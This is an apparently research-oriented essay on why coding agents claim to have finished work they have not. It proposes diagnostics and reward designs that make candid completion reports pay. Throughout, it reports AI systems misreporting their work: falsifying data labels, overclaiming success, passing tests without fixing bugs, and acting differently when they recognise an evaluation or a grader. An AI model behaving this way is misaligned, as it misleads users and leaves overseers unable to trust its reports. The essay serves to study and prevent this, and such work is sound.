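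Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra on a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning setting. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

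Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, also released in September, got the best score of any model so far on an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's alignment testing now includes impossible tasks, which are useful for studying overclaims because the agent can't truthfully report success. But the audit score combines many kinds of behaviour, so it could rise because the model takes fewer irreversible actions, even if its reports are no more accurate.

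METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, to evaluate whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment, so its evaluation is not an independent check on completion reports.

Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews its system card, which has separate sections on impossible tasks, honesty and reward hacking during training. He quotes a finding from an exercise with expert teams, in which the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This is a kind of overclaim, but it could come from poor judgement rather than from a reward for pleasing users.

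### Five possible causes

An alternative to using product signals is to reward an agent for passing tests. An agent can pass the tests without doing the job, so it can truthfully report that all tests pass but be wrong to say the bug is fixed. *The Verification Horizon* examined a Qwen model's runs on training tasks where the reward came from tests alone. In 4.3% of runs, the model retrieved an existing solution, and 72.3% of those runs passed, compared with 60.0% overall. Training on the test results would therefore tend to reinforce retrieving solutions. In another 30% of runs, the model tailored its code to tests it could see, but those runs passed less often than average.

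The Qwen team then filtered out poor tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour. The share of benchmark tasks the agent passed by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. So changing a test-based reward can remove many false successes without changing product signals.

Paid raters and AI judges can also encourage overclaims if they read only the final message, because they can't tell a false claim from a true one. Composer 2's reward for good communication could have this effect if whoever scores the message doesn't compare it with the work.

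A model may also have learned to sound finished before anyone rewarded it for doing so. People mostly write descriptions of code changes when they think the work is done, so a model that imitates those descriptions may announce success by default.

Sometimes an agent overclaims because it has lost the evidence that its work is incomplete. When a long session fills the context window, the software typically replaces earlier material with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed. If the summary omits two failing tests, the agent may report success because nothing in its context contradicts it. To address this, OpenAI lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of the session.

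Cursor trains Composer to write better summaries by applying a session's final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out critical information and this makes the job go badly, training makes such summaries less likely. But if the missing information leads the model to make a false report, and the reward depends on a user who believes it, training would reinforce the bad summary. Lost context and product signals can therefore combine to produce an overclaim.

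Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | When overclaims increase | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Test-based reward | After training on test results | Jobs whose tests miss part of the request |
| Judge who reads only the final message | After training on the judge's scores | Unfinished jobs of all kinds |
| Imitation of confident text | Before reinforcement learning | Jobs that resemble the imitated examples |
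| Lost context | Late in long sessions | Failures that a summary left out |
| Product signals | After the signal enters the reward | Failures that users rarely discover within the reward window |

### A diagnostic procedure

The builder can first use the impossible jobs described for the missing experiment to compare two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. One should come from just before the product signal entered the reward and the other from some time afterwards. Because further training can change an agent's reports by itself, the builder should also continue training from the earlier checkpoint without the signal, for the same number of updates.

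The next step is to vary whether the user can see the failure. For example, the same test could fail in every job, but the user would see the test output in only half of them. The agent has to know whether the user can see the output, or it can't behave differently. The evidence in its log must be equally clear in both kinds of job, because otherwise the agent would also make more honest mistakes when the failure is hidden.

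The table gives invented overclaim rates. It assumes that the version trained without the signal stays at the starting rates.

| | Failure visible to the user | Failure hidden from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new reward | 20% | 22% |
| After, if the reward is users' later reactions | 12% | 34% |
| After, if the reward is a judge who reads only the final message | 30% | 32% |

With users' reactions as the reward, the rate rises by 12 points for hidden failures and falls by 8 for visible ones, so the gap between them widens by 20 points, even though the average across both kinds of job rises only from 21% to 23%. With the judge, both rates rise by 10 points and the gap stays the same. If each rate comes from 200 independent jobs, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 20-point change would be unlikely to be due to chance.

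This pattern can't identify every product signal. Users who give a star rating directly below the completion report, before running anything, are in the same position as the judge, so overclaims could rise equally for visible and hidden failures. Finding the cause would then require comparing checkpoints trained with and without the ratings.

Finally, the builder should compare each false claim with the tool log, which narrows down the explanations:

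- If the log shows the failure and the agent still had that part in its context, lost context isn't the cause.
- If a summary had replaced that part, the builder can restore it and see whether the agent still makes the claim.
- If the agent reports a check it never ran, imitation or a reward for the message is more likely than a weak test.
- If the check ran and passed but the job is unfinished, the test was too weak, and a test-based reward becomes a strong suspect.

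The agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. OpenAI looks for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and found that it became slightly more common during Astra's training. If a model writes about a grader before overclaiming, the builder has a reason to examine that grader. But OpenAI also found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the grader played no part.

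### What the public record can show

GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8% failure rate on the search test is a good case for the procedure. Lost context is an unlikely cause, because the task is very simple and the model has just found that the tool doesn't work. The other four causes remain possible. A reward for correct answers may not have depended on whether the model disclosed the problem, or a judge may have preferred messages without caveats. The model may have imitated confident answers, or users may have rewarded them. A high overclaim rate alone therefore doesn't show that product signals are the cause.

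The same is true of the independent test of agents that left required files unread, because it compared finished models without isolating any part of their training.

Astra's much lower rate isn't enough to identify the cause either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes improvements ranging from the pre-training data mix to the grading during reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of any one change. OpenAI also doesn't describe varying whether users could see the failures in its two deception tests.

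Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that, in OpenAI's tests on conversations resembling ordinary use, GPT-5.5 was much less likely than its predecessor to present a partial answer as complete or make up tool results. But it gave overconfident answers more often, and he considers the overall result "a wash" against one of the baselines. OpenAI thinks measurement errors may explain the increases.

Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 was considerably more honest than Opus 4.7, especially as an agent, but somewhat worse at handling prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads) and other adversarial situations. He thinks Anthropic probably caused this decline by removing some training on such situations to avoid making the model dishonest. If he is right, training unrelated to users' approval had been making Anthropic's models less honest.

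These improvements came while developers had access to a lot of user data, possibly more than before. If the news item about Anthropic's 2025 terms is accurate, Opus 4.8 came after a change that let Anthropic train on more coding sessions. OpenAI had already used thumbs ratings as a reward for GPT-4o. The improvements are evidence that collecting more user data does not inevitably make completion reports worse. They are weaker evidence that product signals are harmless, because the data may never have been used as a reward, or other training may have offset any harm.

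User data can also help a developer find false statements. OpenAI tests its models on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this collection leaves out falsehoods that users believed, because they had no reason to flag them.

The strongest contrary evidence is still the Qwen team's experiment, in which training on engineers' replies improved the model's behaviour scores. But the experiment didn't vary whether users could see a failure, so a larger fall in visible overclaims could have masked a rise in hidden ones.

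Cursor is well placed to fill this gap because it trains Composer on live users' reactions. If it has kept the versions from before and after a period of this training, it could give both the same impossible tasks and check their reports against the tool logs. It would also need, for comparison, a version trained for just as long without users' reactions.

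## Designing a reward under which candour does not lose

If a developer finds that a product signal leads a model to claim it finished more than it did, they can keep the signal and change what it rewards. The first step is to check whether the model's completion report was accurate, because most of the later changes depend on knowing this.

### Checking the report against the work

The builder should compare each claim in the completion report with the user's request, the tool log, the test results and the final code. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, makes a similar comparison. It counts a report as unsupported only if the report conflicts with the agent's recorded actions, the files it delivered or feedback it had already received. Nine reports were unsupported, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. Agents admitted partial completion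 or failure in 21 reports, none of which conflicted with the records.

In four of the unsupported reports, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, described what its final program did in two test cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. A simple rule would catch this by giving no credit for a claim of passing tests unless the tests ran after the last change to the code they cover.

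Checking the agent's text isn't enough. *Learning What to Change* (2026) tested agents that help students and update their learning records. A check of the content passed 93.9% of 180 runs, while a check of the stored records passed only 51.1%.

The accuracy of a model's report on its work needs a separate score from the success of the job. When an attempt fails, a reward based only on success makes everything the model wrote less likely, including the sentence that admits the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*) shielded that sentence from the penalty, and admissions rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

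An accurate report can still mislead if the agent has left out part of the job without saying so. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), agents match orders with delivery records. In one example, an agent drops required orders from its list, completes the rest and writes a report that is literally true. In the library move, an agent could remove the 6 difficult files from its list and truthfully report that every file on the list is done. The builder therefore has to check the report against the user's request, not the agent's own list.

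These checks take computing time and make mistakes. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge, built by the Qwen team, that explores a project and decides whether its tests match the written task. The version given examples and the correct solution averaged 27 turns per task, and about a quarter of its positive verdicts were still wrong. Deleting suspect sessions from the training data does not replace scoring them, because the booking agent trained with such a filter learned to talk users out of booking.

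### Waiting for the consequences, or simulating them

The next change is to lengthen the reward window, so more users discover a failure before the reward is final. If an agent calls a job finished on Monday and the user reverts the code or asks for a repair on Thursday, the builder should lower the reward for Monday's report, not for whatever the agent wrote just before the complaint.

Waiting to assign rewards slows training and means that the data comes from an older version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A builder can limit the problem by updating quickly on signals about code and delaying only the credit for completion reports until the window closes.

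Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), avoid the wait by simulating the consequences. In their main test, a shopping assistant can see the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. For example, the customer might need 8K resolution when none of the three televisions has it. A language model plays the customer, buys one product or none, and then picks the better of two such conversations.

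Liang and colleagues compared feedback the simulated customer gave straight after the decision with feedback it gave after learning whether the product met the requirement. They then measured the customer's true benefit, which was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

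| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The model trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings were nearly perfect, but its customers would have been better off buying nothing.

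Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants initially gave similar ratings to the version trained on immediate feedback (3.74 out of 5) and the version trained with hindsight (3.69). After participants learned whether the product met their requirement, the rating fell to 2.65 for the immediate-feedback version but barely changed for the hindsight version, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the immediate-feedback version and 23% for the hindsight version. An A/B test that used only immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between them.

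Hindsight helps because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. This advantage disappears if the simulator bases the outcome on the assistant's claims, so the builder should give the simulator the facts without the conversation.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a limited window can miss. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, a window of *N* steps misjudges the difference in value between two versions by at most

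γ^(*N* + 1) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − γ),

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest possible values of one step. The last part is the widest possible gap in total value. With a step of one day and γ at 0.9, the error can reach 81% of that gap for a one-day window, 43% for a week and about 4% for 30 days. This assumes that the evaluator sees what happened, so it offers no protection against a missing security check that nobody discovers.

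For the library move, a simulation could delete the old library, run the program and show the rater the result. That would expose the 6 unconverted files within minutes. It would also require an extra run for every session, and it would reveal only the consequences its builder thought to simulate. Nobody has yet reported a test of RLHS on coding agents, whose jobs are far more varied than choosing one of three products.

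### Silence that no check supports

When a session ends without comment from the user, the assistant should receive positive credit only if a check indicates that the work succeeded. For instance, the work might pass hidden tests, or the user might run the changed program without an error.

An agent's own claim of success doesn't count as a check. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent solved 290 tasks and the weaker one 113. When they claimed success, the stronger agent was right 80.7% of the time and the weaker one 44.9%. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times, but the stronger one never did, even though it failed 71 tasks.

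This rule leaves fewer positive examples, and they come mostly from jobs that are easy to check. Auditing a random sample of the other sessions shows what the agent is doing in them.

The builder should keep the unsupported sessions, for the same reason that Cursor stopped discarding broken tool calls. It is safer to score the user's silence in them as 0 and the report as usual. The effect of a 0 depends on the training method, so the builder must check it. In the Qwen team's span-level KTO, a neutral label makes the model imitate the response. In methods that subtract the average reward, a 0 acts as a penalty whenever the average is positive.

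### Code the agent marked as unfinished

Keep rate should leave out code that the agent marked as unfinished. In the example of 200 lines with 30 placeholders, this raises the candid agent's keep rate from 85% to 100%. The agent that overclaims still has an average keep rate of 1 − 0.15*d*, so the candid agent scores higher if any users notice the placeholders.

This exemption gives the agent a reason to mark as unfinished any code that users might change. Suppose it writes 200 lines, and users are certain to keep 100 of them and have an 80% chance of keeping each of the rest. Its expected keep rate is 90%, but marking the second 100 as unfinished would raise the rate to 100%, even if those lines work.

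To prevent this, the builder can count code the assistant marks as unfinished as undone when scoring the task, and count marking finished code as an error when scoring the report. A mark should name the specific code and appear before the user objects. A general warning that some parts may need more work shouldn't count as a mark. The scoring software then has to match statements in the report to lines of code, and it will sometimes match them incorrectly.

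### Admitting faults instead of fixing them

If the reward for admitting faults is too large, an agent can learn to report faults that don't exist, or to stop early and admit that the work is unfinished. Cursor had to fix Composer's reward for a related reason, after asking questions became safer for the model than editing.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how large such a reward can be. They trained two small models to judge Python functions, half of which contained a planted error. A model could answer "correct" and receive a reward of *b* with no check, so bluffing on a faulty function always earned *b*. It could instead answer "buggy" and supply an input that makes the function fail, which earned *r* if a program confirmed the failure.

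If the model finds a valid input with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average and the bluff earns *b*. Honesty should therefore win when

*pr* / *b* > 1.

One of the models started with a *p* of 0.735, so *r* had to be more than 1.36 times *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, which also covered logic and mathematics problems. They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with honest answers on 20% or less of the relevant items, and no run above the threshold collapsed.

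Raising the ratio much further backfired. The table shows how often the two code models labelled correct functions as correct, before training and after 100 steps.

| *pr* / *b* | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 45% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models called about half of the correct functions buggy. Each model had only one run at each ratio, but Bottman and Oblomkov had used measurements from before training to predict that this problem would start at a ratio of about 2.2.

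At a ratio of 1.25, just above the threshold, both models almost stopped reporting bugs before their reporting rates began to rise again. A builder who judged the reward by its first few updates could therefore abandon a reward that works.

Training also needs a mix of jobs the agent can finish and jobs it can't. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model at that ratio on faulty functions alone, within 30 steps it no longer called any correct function correct. Training only on impossible jobs could likewise teach an agent to report failure everywhere. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that if models nearly always finish their training jobs, the reward never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it.

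An admission should also come with evidence. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a model to judge programs written by other models, 85% of which are faulty. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the model's reward rose while its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and it almost stopped running tests. The final reward gives little credit for calling a program faulty unless the model produces an input that makes it fail. For a completion report, the equivalent evidence is the name of a failing test or a list of unconverted files.

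### Confessions in a separate channel

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the main answer. After answering, the model is prompted to write a second message, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

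OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of them, for example, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour.

In another experiment, OpenAI scored both the answers and the confessions with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, and their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures to comply. OpenAI attributes this to telling the truth with evidence usually being easier than inventing a story that convinces the judge. It calls the work a proof of concept and says most missed confessions occurred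 because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

Confessions alone wouldn't correct the report that the user reads. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare a confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour. An agent could tell the user that all 40 files are converted, confess separately that 6 are not, and earn a reward for both the false report and the confession.

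Confessions are more useful for finding overclaims than for preventing them. A builder can count the sessions in which the confession and the completion report disagree, and use that count to judge whether the main reward encourages overclaiming. Lowering a session's reward because of its confession would remove the protection that makes confessing safe.

Rewarding honesty directly also requires some honest reports to reinforce. Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions can increase them only while the model still sometimes makes them. The stronger agent in *CURA* never declared failure, so an agent like it would probably need to imitate examples of candid reports before a reward could help.

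### The library move under two rewards

In the library move, the agent has converted 34 of 40 files and two tests fail. Suppose that faults in two of the converted files cause those failures, and that the candid report names the two files. All the numbers below are invented. The naive reward is

*R* = *K* + *U* − *C*.

- *K* is the share of edited files in which the agent's edits are intact after an hour. Users who know about the two faulty files rewrite them.
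- *U* is the user's reaction within the hour, which is +1 for a positive signal or a silent ending and −1 for a complaint. Of the users who get the candid report, 40% react positively and the rest complain. Of those who get the overclaim, 20% notice the failure and complain.
- *C* is the cost of the agent's working time, which is 0.3 for stopping at 34 files and 0.8 for finishing.

| Term | Finishes the job | Candid partial report | Overclaim |
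|---|---|---|---|
| Kept edits, *K* | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| User's reaction, *U* | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Working time, −*C* | −0.80 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| **Total** | **1.20** | **0.44** | **1.29** |

The overclaim earns the most, and the candid report earns by far the least. The revised reward is

*R* = *F* + *B* + *A* + *K* + *U* − *C*.

- *F* is the share of the 40 files that independent checks find correctly converted.
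- *B* is a bonus of 1 if the whole job passes those checks.
- *A* is the accuracy of the report, which is +1 if it matches the records and discloses the gaps, and −1 if it doesn't.
- *K* now covers a week and leaves out files that the agent marked as faulty.
- *U* also covers a week. A positive signal or silent ending counts as +1 only if the whole job passes the checks. A complaint counts as −1 only if it concerns something the agent didn't disclose. Half of the users notice the overclaim within the week.
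- *C* is unchanged.

| Term | Finishes the job | Candid partial report | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done, *F* | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Completion bonus, *B* | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Report accuracy, *A* | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Kept edits, *K* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| User's reaction, *U* | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Working time, −*C* | −0.80 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| **Total** | **4.20** | **2.50** | **−0.03** |

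Finished work now earns a higher reward than a candid report of unfinished work, which earns more than an overclaim. The accuracy term matters most when users never discover the failure. Without it, an unnoticed overclaim would earn 1.50, the same as the candid report.

The term for work done, *F*, keeps the agent from stopping early. Suppose the agent converts 10 files, admits this and loses 0.1 for the time taken. It earns 0.25 + 1 + 1 − 0.1, or 2.15, less than the 2.50 for the candid report at 34 files. Without *F*, it would earn 1.90 for stopping at 10 files and 1.70 for stopping at 34, so it would do better to quit early. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a real coding reward that gives similar partial credit, with positive feedback for failed attempts that pass some of the tests.

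The agent may not know whether it can finish. If it keeps working, fails anyway and reports the failure honestly, it earns 2.00. Continuing therefore raises its expected reward if its chance of success is above 0.5 / 2.2, or about 23%. A builder who wants the agent to persist on harder jobs can raise the bonus.

The ordering depends on the checks being right. If they wrongly pass the unfinished job, the overclaim looks accurate and gets 3.67, while the candid report looks false and gets 2.10. With these numbers, the overclaim has the higher average if the checks wrongly pass more than about 62% of such jobs. A more cautious builder would give no accuracy score when the checks contradict the agent's admission, and would send the session to a person.

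### A release check

A corrected reward doesn't guarantee that the model will be candid. Feng and colleagues trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic task, changing only the random seed. The share of problems solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In 19 runs with a larger model, the share of failures presented as successes ranged from 2% to 59%. These runs rewarded only correct answers, so an explicit reward for accurate reports might give steadier results. Some other model families varied less. Still, a builder can't assume that because one training run produced a candid model, the next will too.

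Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting version on failed attempts. In the larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures. In the smaller model, they stayed at 18%, and it solved fewer problems.

Before release, the builder should therefore test each new version on the same planted failures and ordinary jobs used in the final test of the missing experiment. If the version overclaims on none of 300 independent impossible jobs, the builder can be 95% confident that its overclaim rate on such jobs is below about 1%.

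The builder should test the reward itself by writing an accurate report and a misleading one for each of several hundred saved jobs and running both through the reward. The misleading report overclaims if the job is unfinished and admits a failure that didn't happen if it is finished. The accurate report should score higher in every type of job, since an average could hide a problem with failures that users rarely see. Most of this test is cheap enough to repeat whenever the reward changes. Measuring users' reactions costs more, because the builder has to show the reports to paid testers who work on copies of projects and later learn whether the reports were accurate.

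Before seeing any A/B results, the builder should set limits on report errors and commit to holding back any version that breaks one, however much users like it. One limit might block a release if overclaims could plausibly exceed 2% of impossible jobs, and another if false admissions exceed 2% of finished ones. OpenAI made a similar commitment after the GPT-4o update, but its version allows it to act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions. Numerical limits leave less room for argument when the A/B results are good. They will sometimes hold back a version that is better overall, but the team that wants to release it shouldn't be able to loosen them.

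People should also audit a random sample of real sessions, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model related to OpenAI's o3 different beliefs about what its grader rewards. When the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, its rate of breaking promises fell sharply, to 9%. A model like this could pass every planted-failure test and still overclaim to users.

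*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives auditors useful categories, based on 339 claims. Agents misreported what they had observed, cited evidence that didn't support the claim, overstated their success, or gave faulty technical explanations. These cases all came to light because a user challenged the agent and it admitted the error, so auditors also need to include sessions that ended without a complaint.

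A company that releases a new version every five hours can't audit each one by hand, but it can run the automated tests on every version, have people audit sessions each week, and withdraw any version that fails. The auditors' verdicts should stay out of the training reward, or the model may learn to satisfy the auditors. If the auditors find clearly more overclaims than the planted-failure test did, the company should apply the release limits to the auditors' figure.
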